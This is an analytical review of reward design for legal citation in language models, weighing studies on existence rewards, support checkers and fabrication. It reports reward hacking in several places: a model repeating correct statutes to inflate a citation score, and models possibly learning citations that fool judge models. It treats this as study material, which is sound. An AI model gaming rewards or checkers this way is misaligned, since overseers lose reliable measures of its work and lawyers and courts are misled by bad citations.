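The existence reward is the share of citations in the model's reasoning that match an official text in name, number and wording. A citation to a real article fails this check if the number is wrong or the wording is loosely paraphrased, so a failed citation is not always fabricated. Short quotations are also more likely to pass than long ones, because they have fewer words to get wrong.

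The measure comes from *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025). The existence reward leaves out the paper's other two measures, which are whether the cited statutes are relevant to the question and whether the legal claims in the answer are true.

To see whether a higher reward meant better legal work, Hu and colleagues compared the statutes in each answer with those the court had applied. The benchmark scores the match with a standard formula called F1:

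statute score = 2 × statutes in both lists ÷ (statutes in the answer + statutes the court applied)

If the court applied five statutes and the answer lists four, three of them correct, the score is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. All three models' average scores are close to that. Each statute counts once, however many times the answer cites it.

### What the model learned

| | No existence reward | Reward always on | Reward switched off |
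|---|---|---|---|
| Existence reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Statute score | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |
| Citations that pass, per answer (estimate) | 1.7 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| Citations that fail, per answer (estimate) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With the reward always on, the share of citations that passed the check rose from 54% to 93%, mainly because the model gave many more citations that passed. Their number rose from about 1.7 to 11.6 per answer, while the estimated number that failed fell by about half, from about 1.5 to 0.8.

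Repetition can account for all the extra citations. Total citations rose 3.9-fold, and mentions of each correct, relevant statute rose 4.0-fold. If the model repeated its other statutes at the same rate, the average answer contained about two and a half different statutes before and after training.

Hu and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Each time an answer repeats a real citation, an invented one counts for less, and GRPO reinforces the longer answer because it scores higher than the others in its group.

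Deleting the invented citation would give a score of 1, which repetition cannot reach while that citation remains. But to delete it, the model has to identify which citation is wrong, whereas it can gain from repetition with just one statute it can quote correctly. Repetition also carries little risk under the primary rewards if they too count each statute once, while adding irrelevant statutes would lower the statute score. That is probably why the model repeated correct law instead of padding its answers with other real articles.

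The fall in failed citations also raised the reward, but by less than repetition did. If the model had kept making 1.5 failed citations per answer and only added real ones, the reward would have reached about 0.88. If it had kept to 3.18 citations per answer and only reduced the failures to 0.8, the reward would have reached about 0.74.

These counts are approximate because they come from multiplying one average by another. Suppose one answer contains a single citation, which fails, and another contains nine, which all pass. The average reward is 0.5 and the average number of citations is 5, so multiplying them gives 2.5 failures per answer, when the true figure is 0.5. The reward also covers only the model's reasoning, while the citation counts are for whole responses. The real fall in failures could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

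### Where did the failed citations go?

The statute score rose by only 0.002, which is surprising if the model was citing false law less often. In the example where the court applied five statutes and the answer lists four, suppose the fourth statute in the answer is invented. The table shows how each score changes depending on what the model does with that invented statute.

| The invented statute | Existence reward | Statute score |
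|---|---|---|
| Stays in the answer | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Disappears | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gives way to a statute the court applied | 1 | 0.89 |
| Gives way to a real but irrelevant statute | 1 | 0.67 |

The formula scores an invented statute the same as an irrelevant one, since neither is on the court's list. A model that replaced invented statutes with irrelevant ones would get a higher existence reward and an unchanged statute score, which is close to what Hu and colleagues found. If their model had often dropped the invented statutes or found the right ones, its statute score should have risen more.

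A harmless explanation is also possible. Some failed citations probably named the right article but misquoted it. Correcting the quotation would make the citation pass without changing the list of statutes, so the statute score would stay the same. The reward would then have reduced false quotations without moving errors elsewhere. The published averages fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require comparing the citations in the two sets of answers.

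Neither explanation covers misread authority. A statute counts as correct if the court applied it, even if the model misstates what it requires or draws the wrong conclusion from it. Hu and colleagues print one criminal case that illustrates this gap. The defendant had sold gasoline without a licence, and the court sentenced him to eight months in prison, suspended for a year's probation. Before any legal training, Qwen3-8B proposed a year in prison. It cited three real articles of the Criminal Law, but none of the three that the court had applied on probation. It would still have received the full existence reward if its quotations were accurate.

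*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026), an audit of legal benchmarks, reports that models often cite real but wrong statutes even when they reach the right result. Gemma, one of the models it covers, gave 371 correct answers to civil law questions without citing the expected provision, and in 241 of them it cited something else. About 42% of the wrong citations were within 50 articles of the right one, so many of them probably named a real neighbouring article. A reward that only checks whether the cited law exists can't discourage such citations.

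ChJGBench also scores the disputed issues that a model identifies, the reasons it gives for its judgment, and outcomes such as the criminal charge, the fine and the length of the sentence. Hu and colleagues do not report these scores for the experiment on the existence reward, only for their complete method, which also includes the support reward and four others.

Under the complete method, eight of the benchmark's eleven scores rose and three fell, each by at most 0.005. The statute score rose by 0.022 and the judicial reasons score by 0.003. The existence reward therefore did no obvious damage when combined with the other rewards, but they could have hidden a small harm.

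### The comparison that is missing

The experiment also lacks a version trained with the primary rewards alone. Both versions with an existence reward also had primary rewards, so without the existence reward the 0.002 gain in the statute score might have been larger, or it might have been zero. A larger gain would mean that learning to repeat citations had used up training that could have improved the choice of statutes.

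A separate test on the full benchmark suggests that the primary rewards do little by themselves. They raised the model's average score from 0.7667 to 0.7684. With all six extra rewards switched on, the average was 0.7671. Hu and colleagues suggest that the rewards may have conflicted with each other.

Differences that small could easily be chance. When Hu and colleagues trained the base model five times, changing only the order of the six rewards, the average score varied between 0.6671 and 0.6735. That range is three times as wide as the 0.002 gain in the statute score. They also give no margin of error for the experiment on the existence reward and don't say how many cases it used. The safest reading is that the choice of statutes didn't measurably change. The rise in citations from three per answer to twelve is so large that it is unlikely to be chance.

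### Switching the reward off

The version with the automatic schedule did better. Every 100 training steps, the schedule tests the model on a separate set of cases. If the best score has improved by less than 0.0005 over four tests, it switches off the extra reward, restores the best saved version of the model, and continues training with the primary rewards alone.

This version cited 4.27 statutes per answer, about a third as many as the version with a constant reward, and its statute score was 0.681. Its existence reward was much lower (0.761 compared with 0.934), but its answers contained only slightly more failed citations (about 1.0 compared with 0.8). Most of the difference in existence reward therefore comes from the number of real citations in the denominator, which doesn't measure how much false law an answer contains.

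With the existence reward on in Hu and colleagues' main training run, scores on the separate set of cases improved at first, then levelled off. Moderate pressure from this reward may therefore help, or at least do no harm, before the model turns to repetition. This fits a common pattern in reward hacking, in which the score and performance on the real goal improve together until the model runs out of legitimate ways to raise the score.

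But the better statute score can't be credited to the existence reward. After the switch-off, the model trained on the primary rewards alone. The schedule also returns to the version that did best on real tasks, which would help even if the existence reward had no effect. On the full benchmark, removing this step lowered the average from 0.7786 to 0.7718, and that drop is more than half of the schedule's advantage over keeping all the rewards on.

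A simpler fix would be to count each statute only once in the existence reward. The model would then gain nothing by repeating a statute, but it could still add real statutes that are irrelevant to the case. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a study of rewards for supported sentences outside law, found that common defences against one shortcut led models to another. Developers who block repetition should therefore check whether the model has found another shortcut.

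### Counting citations without checking them

An existence reward looks better than one that merely counts citations. Sahoo and Shenk trained the same base model, Qwen3-8B, on a reward that gave citations a weight of 1, legal jargon 0.7 and length 0.3, each measured against the model's output before training. They then tested the trained model on 16 kinds of yes-or-no question from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks.

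Accuracy fell to 7.2%, mainly because most answers no longer contained a yes or a no. It fell on all 16 tasks, and on nine of them the model got nothing right. Citations rose about tenfold, but only from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer.

Sahoo and Shenk prove that under this reward a model that never commits to an answer scores at least as high as one that does, provided both write equally long and citation-heavy text. This follows because the reward ignores the answer. The proof shows that the model had no incentive to answer, but not that training taught it to avoid answering.

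A more ordinary explanation is that the 256-token limit cut off the last line. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit. Sahoo and Shenk say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish between the two explanations, but they have not done so.

It is also unclear whether the model still reasons as well as it did before. On the main set of 320 questions, it was right more often than before when it answered. On a smaller set of 84 questions, its accuracy when it answered fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but it answered only five of them and got one right. Both results are based on too few answers to mean much.

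The citations themselves are hard to judge because Sahoo and Shenk's program kept only one word from each party's name, so an odd name is not proof of fabrication. "Shoe v. Washington", for example, is probably the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*. In the smaller set, they found 12 case names after training. Five were *Boxx v. Long*, and another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a well-known 1986 Supreme Court decision.

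Sahoo and Shenk suggest rewarding a model only for citations that appear in a case database. They did not test this, and the repetition that Hu and colleagues found gives reason to expect problems. A reward that counts real citations rises each time the model repeats a case, at least until it reaches the cap that Sahoo and Shenk place on each part of the reward. It also does not fall when the model adds an invented case, as a reward based on the share of real citations would. Counting each case only once and subtracting invented ones would fix both problems, but the model would still get full credit for citing a real case that it misread.

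### Does ordinary training already reward fabrication?

Developers may reward fake citations by accident. If the people or programs that grade a model's answers prefer answers with sources but don't look up the sources, an invented case raises the score as much as a real one. Naboulsi looked for signs of this in released models and published his predictions before running the tests.

The twelve models belong to three families, each with a base model trained only to predict text and three later versions. The developers trained one version on example answers, the next on preferences between answers, and the last through a final stage before release.

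On questions with real but obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.78% for base models to 56.66% for the final versions. Part of that rise comes from the final versions citing more often, which gives them more chances to fabricate. In the OLMo family, 5.3% of the base model's answers included a citation, compared with 76.3% of the final model's.

Most of the increase had already appeared after training on example answers. At that point, the odds of fabrication were ten times those of the base models, and they were seventeen times the base models' odds after each of the two later stages. Training on examples involves no reward, which counts against rewards being the main cause. Rewards could still have an indirect influence if developers chose the examples because graders liked answers with sources.

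Fabrication rose about as steeply on questions with obscure sources as on those with well-known ones, though Naboulsi had predicted a steeper rise on questions with obscure sources than on the others. If models fabricate only because they can't recall a source, they should behave alike when the source is obscure and when none exists. A difference between those two cases would suggest that something else, such as a learned reward, contributes to fabrication.

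With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three models, which raised the chance to 83%, and the estimate moved slightly in the opposite direction. The prediction therefore failed a reasonable but not decisive test.

Asking for citations had a much clearer effect, more than doubling fabrication in post-trained models. The request raised fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models, by 42.5 percentage points in law and about 48 points in science and medicine. Three of the four base models in the enlarged set fabricated less when asked for citations, but the fourth model's fabrication rate (Qwen2.5-72B) rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, and Naboulsi does not know why.

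Naboulsi also built a simple grader that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It picked the final OLMo model's answer over the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that fell to 51.6%, close to chance. A grader like this would reward models for citing more, whether or not their sources exist. In this study, the models that cited more also fabricated more.

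That shows how a carelessly designed reward could encourage fabrication, but not that this happened. Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that obeys a request for sources without being able to check them will invent some. Proving the cause would require changing the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not do.

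Hu and colleagues changed a reward during training, and failed citations appear to have become rarer. But the models in Naboulsi's study were not rewarded for citing law that exists, so the two results are only loosely related. Rewards can affect how a model cites, but it is unknown how much of the fabrication in released models comes from rewards.

### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to change only the reward for citing law that exists and then count how often the model misreads its sources. Hu and colleagues used such a reward but did not count misreadings. Sahoo and Shenk did not reward models for citing law that exists, and Naboulsi did not train models with a reward or record misread sources.

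*Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) tests a similar reward on Thai law. The reward gives up to half a point if the cited sections were among those supplied in the prompt, and up to one more point if they match the correct ones. The models were trained on both parts together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the first. A model trained only on the first part might learn to cite any section in the prompt.

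The nearest equivalent study uses tables instead of law. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained models to answer questions about a table and cite the cells behind each step of their reasoning. One reward checked that the cited cells existed in the table. Another used a language model to judge whether the cells supported the step. When they removed the reward for support and kept the others, the support score was 0.03 instead of 0.97.

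The support score of 0.03 is also well below where the models began. Before reinforcement learning, the largest models in the two families scored 0.23 and 0.29. Training that checked existence but not support therefore made support worse, which is consistent with errors being relocated.

However, the existence reward probably didn't cause the decline. Nearly all the models' citations already pointed to real cells before this training, so there was almost no fabrication to suppress. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also rewarded the models for citing no more than three cells per step, which may have led them to leave out the cells that mattered. Citing law also differs from citing a table, because a model can see all of a table's few dozen cells, while a legal database holds millions of opinions.

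Other evidence suggests that citation quality may stay the same when it isn't rewarded. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examined search agents rewarded for correct answers, and measured how often they cited a passage for a sentence it had not produced. For one agent, Search-R1, the rate differed from the original model's by between −1.2 and +4.3 percentage points across four sets of questions, and zero was within the margin of error for each set. In law, the same pattern would mean residual errors. But the agents' reward did not check citations, so the result is weak evidence of what pressure to cite real ones would do.

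Hu and colleagues' models would be well suited to the missing test, because much of the work is already done. The test would need one more version, trained with the primary rewards alone, and a count that ignores repeated citations. Lawyers could then compare what each answer claims about a statute with the statute's text. Detecting a rise in misreadings from 10% to 12.5% would take 2,500 citations from each version, or roughly 1,000 answers at about two and a half different statutes per answer. ChJGBench has more than three times as many cases as needed.

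## Do checks on whether a source supports the claim reach the reasoning?

A support check can catch cases where a model misreads a real authority, which an existence check would miss, but it may not improve the legal analysis. In the clearest test so far, researchers rewarded a Thai legal model for citing the right sections of law. Its citation score rose by more than half, but its answers got slightly worse. Automated support checkers also tend to accept a real source on the right topic even when it doesn't support the claim. Training a model against such a checker could therefore shift its errors to citations of real, on-topic sources that don't support its claims.

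### What each check misses

| Check | What it compares | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation match | Quoted words with the opinion | Misstatements without quotation marks, and real words out of context |
| Citator | The cited case with later decisions | Overruled law stated without a citation, and good law that doesn't apply |
| Expert's list | Cited provisions with those an expert would cite | A wrong account of the right provision |
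| Model as judge | The claim with the source | Sources on the right topic that don't support the claim |
| Score for the conclusion | The final answer with a reference answer | Right answers reached by bad reasoning |

Quotation matching checks only wording. Liu and colleagues planted false quotations by replacing a word or two with synonyms, so a program could catch every one without finding a legal error. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces a citation from a court filing that attributes to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The opinion does not contain that sentence, but the idea resembles principles in the wider series of *Zubulake* rulings.

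A citator can flag only problems in later decisions that its publisher has linked to the case. Even for *Mata v. Avianca*, the UNC Law Library found different numbers of citing decisions in June 2026, with 289 in Shepard's and 265 in KeyCite. The gap may only reflect which decisions each service covers. A citator also doesn't show whether a case that is still good law answers the question at hand.

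### Rewarding the right sections of Thai law

Comparing citations with an expert's list comes closer to legal analysis, because choosing the law that governs a problem is part of solving it. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, tests this with GRPO on three small models. Each prompt contains a question and up to ten sections of Thai law that a search program retrieved. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a list of citations.

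The citation reward has three parts:

- Format earns up to 1 point for putting the reasoning, answer and citations in the required structure.
- "Non-hallucination" earns up to 0.5 if the cited sections were in the prompt. A real section that the search missed counts as a hallucination.
- Citation F1 earns up to 1 for matching the expert's list, but only if the answer passes the other two tests.

F1 is twice the number of sections that appear in both lists, divided by the lists' combined length, as in the statute score that Hu and colleagues used. Suppose the expert's list contains sections 10 and 20, and the prompt contains both of these and the irrelevant section 30. Section 40 is real but not in the prompt. In the table, a single citation from outside the prompt is assumed to be enough to fail the second test.

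| Sections cited | Format | In the prompt | F1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 and 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 10, 20 and 40 | 1 | 0 | Not awarded | 1.0 |

An answer that cites both correct sections and adds a real one from memory scores lower than an answer that cites only an irrelevant section from the prompt. This scoring makes sense if the search is reliable, but if the search misses the governing law, the reward trains the model to cite whatever the search found.

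Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested the models on corporate and commercial law, which resembled the training questions, and on tax rulings, which were unfamiliar and harder. GPT-4o scored each response on how much of the reference answer it covered and whether it was consistent with that answer. The researchers also trained a version of one model, OpenThaiGPT1.5, with only the citation rewards.

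| OpenThaiGPT1.5 | Citation F1 | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar law** | | | |
| Before this training | 0.430 | 0.556 | 0.823 |
| Citation rewards only | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.804 |
| With a reward for similarity to the reference answer | 0.702 | 0.721 | 0.855 |
| With a reward for coverage and consistency | 0.720 | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| **Unfamiliar tax law** | | | |
| Before this training | 0.185 | 0.337 | 0.540 |
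| Citation rewards only | 0.166 | 0.313 | 0.533 |
| With a reward for similarity to the reference answer | 0.248 | 0.250 | 0.600 |
| With a reward for coverage and consistency | 0.209 | 0.367 | 0.560 |

With citation rewards alone, the model got much better at choosing familiar law but no better at answering questions with it. The share of answers that contradicted the reference rose from 17.7% to 19.6%. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that optimizing citations alone harms overall quality, but it is safer to say that the answers failed to improve. The harm is small, and the three runs repeated only the test, so nobody knows how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

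This is not quite evidence of relocation, because the researchers did not report how often the model cited sections from outside the prompt before and after training. Without those figures, a reader can't tell whether suppressing such citations caused the decline. The researchers also did not train a version with an answer reward but no citation reward. Still, adding either answer reward to the citation rewards improved the citations on familiar law as well as the answers, which suggests the two tasks can help each other.

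With citation rewards alone, all three scores on tax law fell slightly, by amounts that could easily be chance. The version with the similarity reward cited tax law better than before but covered less of the reference answer. That reward, which compares the overall meaning of two texts, tracked answer quality reasonably well on familiar law but hardly at all on tax law. The search program was also much weaker on tax law, and the researchers estimate that it limited citation F1 there to about 0.48, compared with 0.92 on familiar law.

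Results from larger commercial models show even more clearly that citation and answer scores can diverge. On familiar law, GPT-4o had the highest citation score of three such models (0.714), followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.651) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.595). The order was reversed for coverage and consistency. On tax law, Claude scored highest on all three measures and Gemini lowest. The reversal could be chance, since only three models were compared, but it would be risky to judge their answers by their citations.

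The order in which a model writes its answer and citations also matters. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues made the model list its citations before its answer, citation F1 on familiar law fell from 0.702 to 0.655, and the answers got slightly worse too. They suggest that writing the answer first may help the model gather what it needs to cite. If so, a good list of citations doesn't necessarily show what the answer was based on.

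### Asking a model to judge the support

For their support reward, Hu and colleagues used a model, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, to judge whether the cited statutes support the conclusion. This goes further than a list of section numbers, which can't show whether an answer describes those sections correctly.

This reward can still miss law that the answer leaves out, because a wrong conclusion can be consistent with an incomplete set of statutes. In the gasoline case, the articles Qwen3-8B cited were relevant to the prison sentence it proposed, so Gemini could reasonably have given full marks even though the answer left out the law on probation.

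Hu and colleagues never trained their full system without the support reward, so the reward's effect is unknown. In their main run, scores on the development cases rose past their earlier peak after the support reward replaced the existence reward. But the primary rewards were active throughout, so further training on them could have produced the gain.

The complete method improved the model's written reasoning. Gemini rated it more factually correct than that of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, in 64.5% of comparisons, against 16.5% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. Much of that gain may come from the worked examples used before reinforcement learning. Gemini also scored the support reward, so the model may have learned to write reasoning that Gemini rates highly. In a check on 500 comparisons, Gemini agreed with the majority of three legally trained annotators 84% of the time, but this check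 did not test how well Gemini judges whether a statute supports a conclusion.

*LexReward* scores more aspects of a legal answer's quality separately. "Style" covers wording. "Element" covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision, and a language model rates each of these four from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer. "Chain" covers whether the reasoning steps are complete, correct, in order and free of repetition.

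An ablation tested the statute score on its own. Five models answered the same questions about Chinese law, and the researchers used different parts of the Element score to choose the best answer.

| Basis for choosing | Statute prediction | Case analysis | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of the five models) | 53.4 | 35.9 | 49.6 |
| Statutes only | 79.5 | 39.2 | 60.0 |
| Decision only | 79.5 | 31.8 | 55.7 |
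| All four parts | 79.0 | 39.4 | 60.3 |

Choosing answers by statutes alone worked almost as well as using all four parts. About half of the gain in the average came from statute prediction itself, as one would expect from a score for statutes. Case analysis, the task closest to legal reasoning, rose by only 3.3 points, but selecting for better statutes did not make it worse. However, choosing among finished answers gives a model no chance to learn a shortcut, so training on the statute score could turn out differently.

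### Scoring the conclusion

A score for the final answer can penalize bad inferences that leave every citation intact, but it also rewards lucky guesses. In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on multiple-choice legal questions, many from a public set of exam-style problems. The model earned 0.9 points for a correct choice and 0.1 for correct formatting. A language model then compared the reasoning with the expected answer and added as much as 0.2 points.

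Under these weights, a correct choice scores 1.0 with worthless reasoning and 1.2 with sound reasoning, while a wrong choice with fully approved reasoning scores 0.3. The weights therefore reward better reasoning somewhat, but they reward picking the right option far more.

In the LexReward results on 1,000 Chinese tort cases, training that rewarded only the result raised the score for the judgment from 36.1 to 37.6 but lowered the score for its legal basis, the statutes, from 39.4 to 37.9. Training with a learned reward for the whole chain of reasoning did better, scoring 38.5 for the judgment and 39.6 for the statutes. However, the original Qwen3-8B had scored 42.1 for the statutes before any legal training, so even this reward did not restore what earlier training had lost.

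### How accurate are automated support checkers?

Verma tested fourteen model configurations on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Each model received a passage and the text of the cited source, or only the cited page if the citation gave one, and judged whether the source supported the passage.

To create errors, Verma replaced some citations with an unrelated case, some with another case cited in the same document, and some with a different page of the same case. The table gives the share of errors that four configurations missed and the share of sound citations they wrongly flagged.

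| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4, with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Court opinions** | | | | |
| Missed: unrelated case | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Missed: case from the same document | 8.4% | 9.7% | 18.8% | 11.5% |
| Missed: wrong page | 39.4% | 40.2% | 63.5% | 43.7% |
| False alarms | 34.9% | 13.1% | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| **Legal briefs** | | | | |
| Missed: wrong page | 20.4% | 18.0% | 46.0% | 17.3% |
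| False alarms | 50.8% | 14.4% | 5.4% | 11.9% |

The models rejected nearly all unrelated cases, but they often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the right topic. When told to verify that the cited page itself supported the claim, they caught 7 to 36 percentage points more of these errors but also raised more false alarms.

Citations swapped for another case in the same document are probably the errors most relevant to relocation, because a model that can't invent a case may well cite a real one on a related subject. Across all fourteen configurations, the checkers missed between 7% and 26% of these swaps. They did much better on these than on wrong pages, but a model might choose a closer match than Verma's substitution did, which could be harder to catch.

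Some of the apparent misses may not be mistakes. A neighbouring page can support the same claim, and three legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with Verma's labels only 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Verma also doesn't claim that the planted errors match those language models make. A judge model can make its own errors, since, as *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) notes, models sometimes distort or overgeneralize a legal source they have been given.

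Checking is harder when the model also has to find the source. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, an agent built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of planted faults of all kinds but had an F1 score of only 55.0%. Those figures imply that about 41% of its flags were correct. It took an average of 15.3 steps to check each excerpt.

Missed errors matter more in training than in ordinary checking because training rewards the model for them. Suppose a model has no authority for a claim, and it gets 0 points for leaving the claim uncited and 1 point for a citation that the judge accepts. If the judge misses 40% of bad citations, citing an unsuitable case gets 0.4 points on average. With a 10% miss rate, the average is 0.1, so the model still scores higher by citing an unsuitable case than by citing nothing.

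Deducting points for rejected citations, as Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers, would help. The deduction has to exceed 0.67 points if the judge misses 40% of bad citations (0.4 ÷ 0.6), but only 0.11 points if it misses 10%. Even then, training could teach the model to favour the kinds of bad citation that the judge accepts, which would raise both the miss rate and the support score the developer sees. None of the legal experiments tests for this by having lawyers reread the citations after training.

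### What human checking costs

A lawyer can read the authorities instead. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, ten of them misread, and each takes 15 minutes to check, though opinions vary greatly in length. Reading all 100 would take 25 hours. If the misreadings were as hard to spot as wrong pages in court opinions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would flag about six of the ten misread citations and 12 of the sound ones. Reading only those 18 would take four and a half hours and leave about four misread authorities in the brief.

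Suppressing fabrication does not necessarily reduce the work of checking citations. The versions of GPT-4o that Liu and colleagues tested invented far fewer cases than GPT-3.5 did, but the real cases they cited were less well known. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. Newer models also cite more cases per document. Lesser-known cases may suit an argument better, but they are harder to verify, and lawyers have told judges that they lacked the time to check AI-written citations. When lawyers don't check, the work falls to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges.

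In *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), the Florida Supreme Court made whoever signs a filing responsible for verifying that its authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June, according to the National Law Review. It also covers people without lawyers, and the ABA Journal lists reprimand, dismissal and attorney fees among the possible sanctions.

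"Accurately cited" could mean only that the name, number and page are right, or also that the authority supports the proposition. The National Law Review lists unsupported propositions among the concerns behind the rule, and this favours the broader reading. Neither reading clearly covers a bad inference from sound authority, but a court could look to another part of the rule, under which signers represent that there are good grounds to support the document (NY Daily Record, 2026).

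The rule holds signers responsible for errors without checking whether they read anything. In a related order, the Florida Supreme Court (2026) explained that the statewide rule removes the need for local requirements to disclose AI use. Without those disclosures, researchers may find it harder to identify which Florida briefs used AI and compare their errors with those in other briefs.
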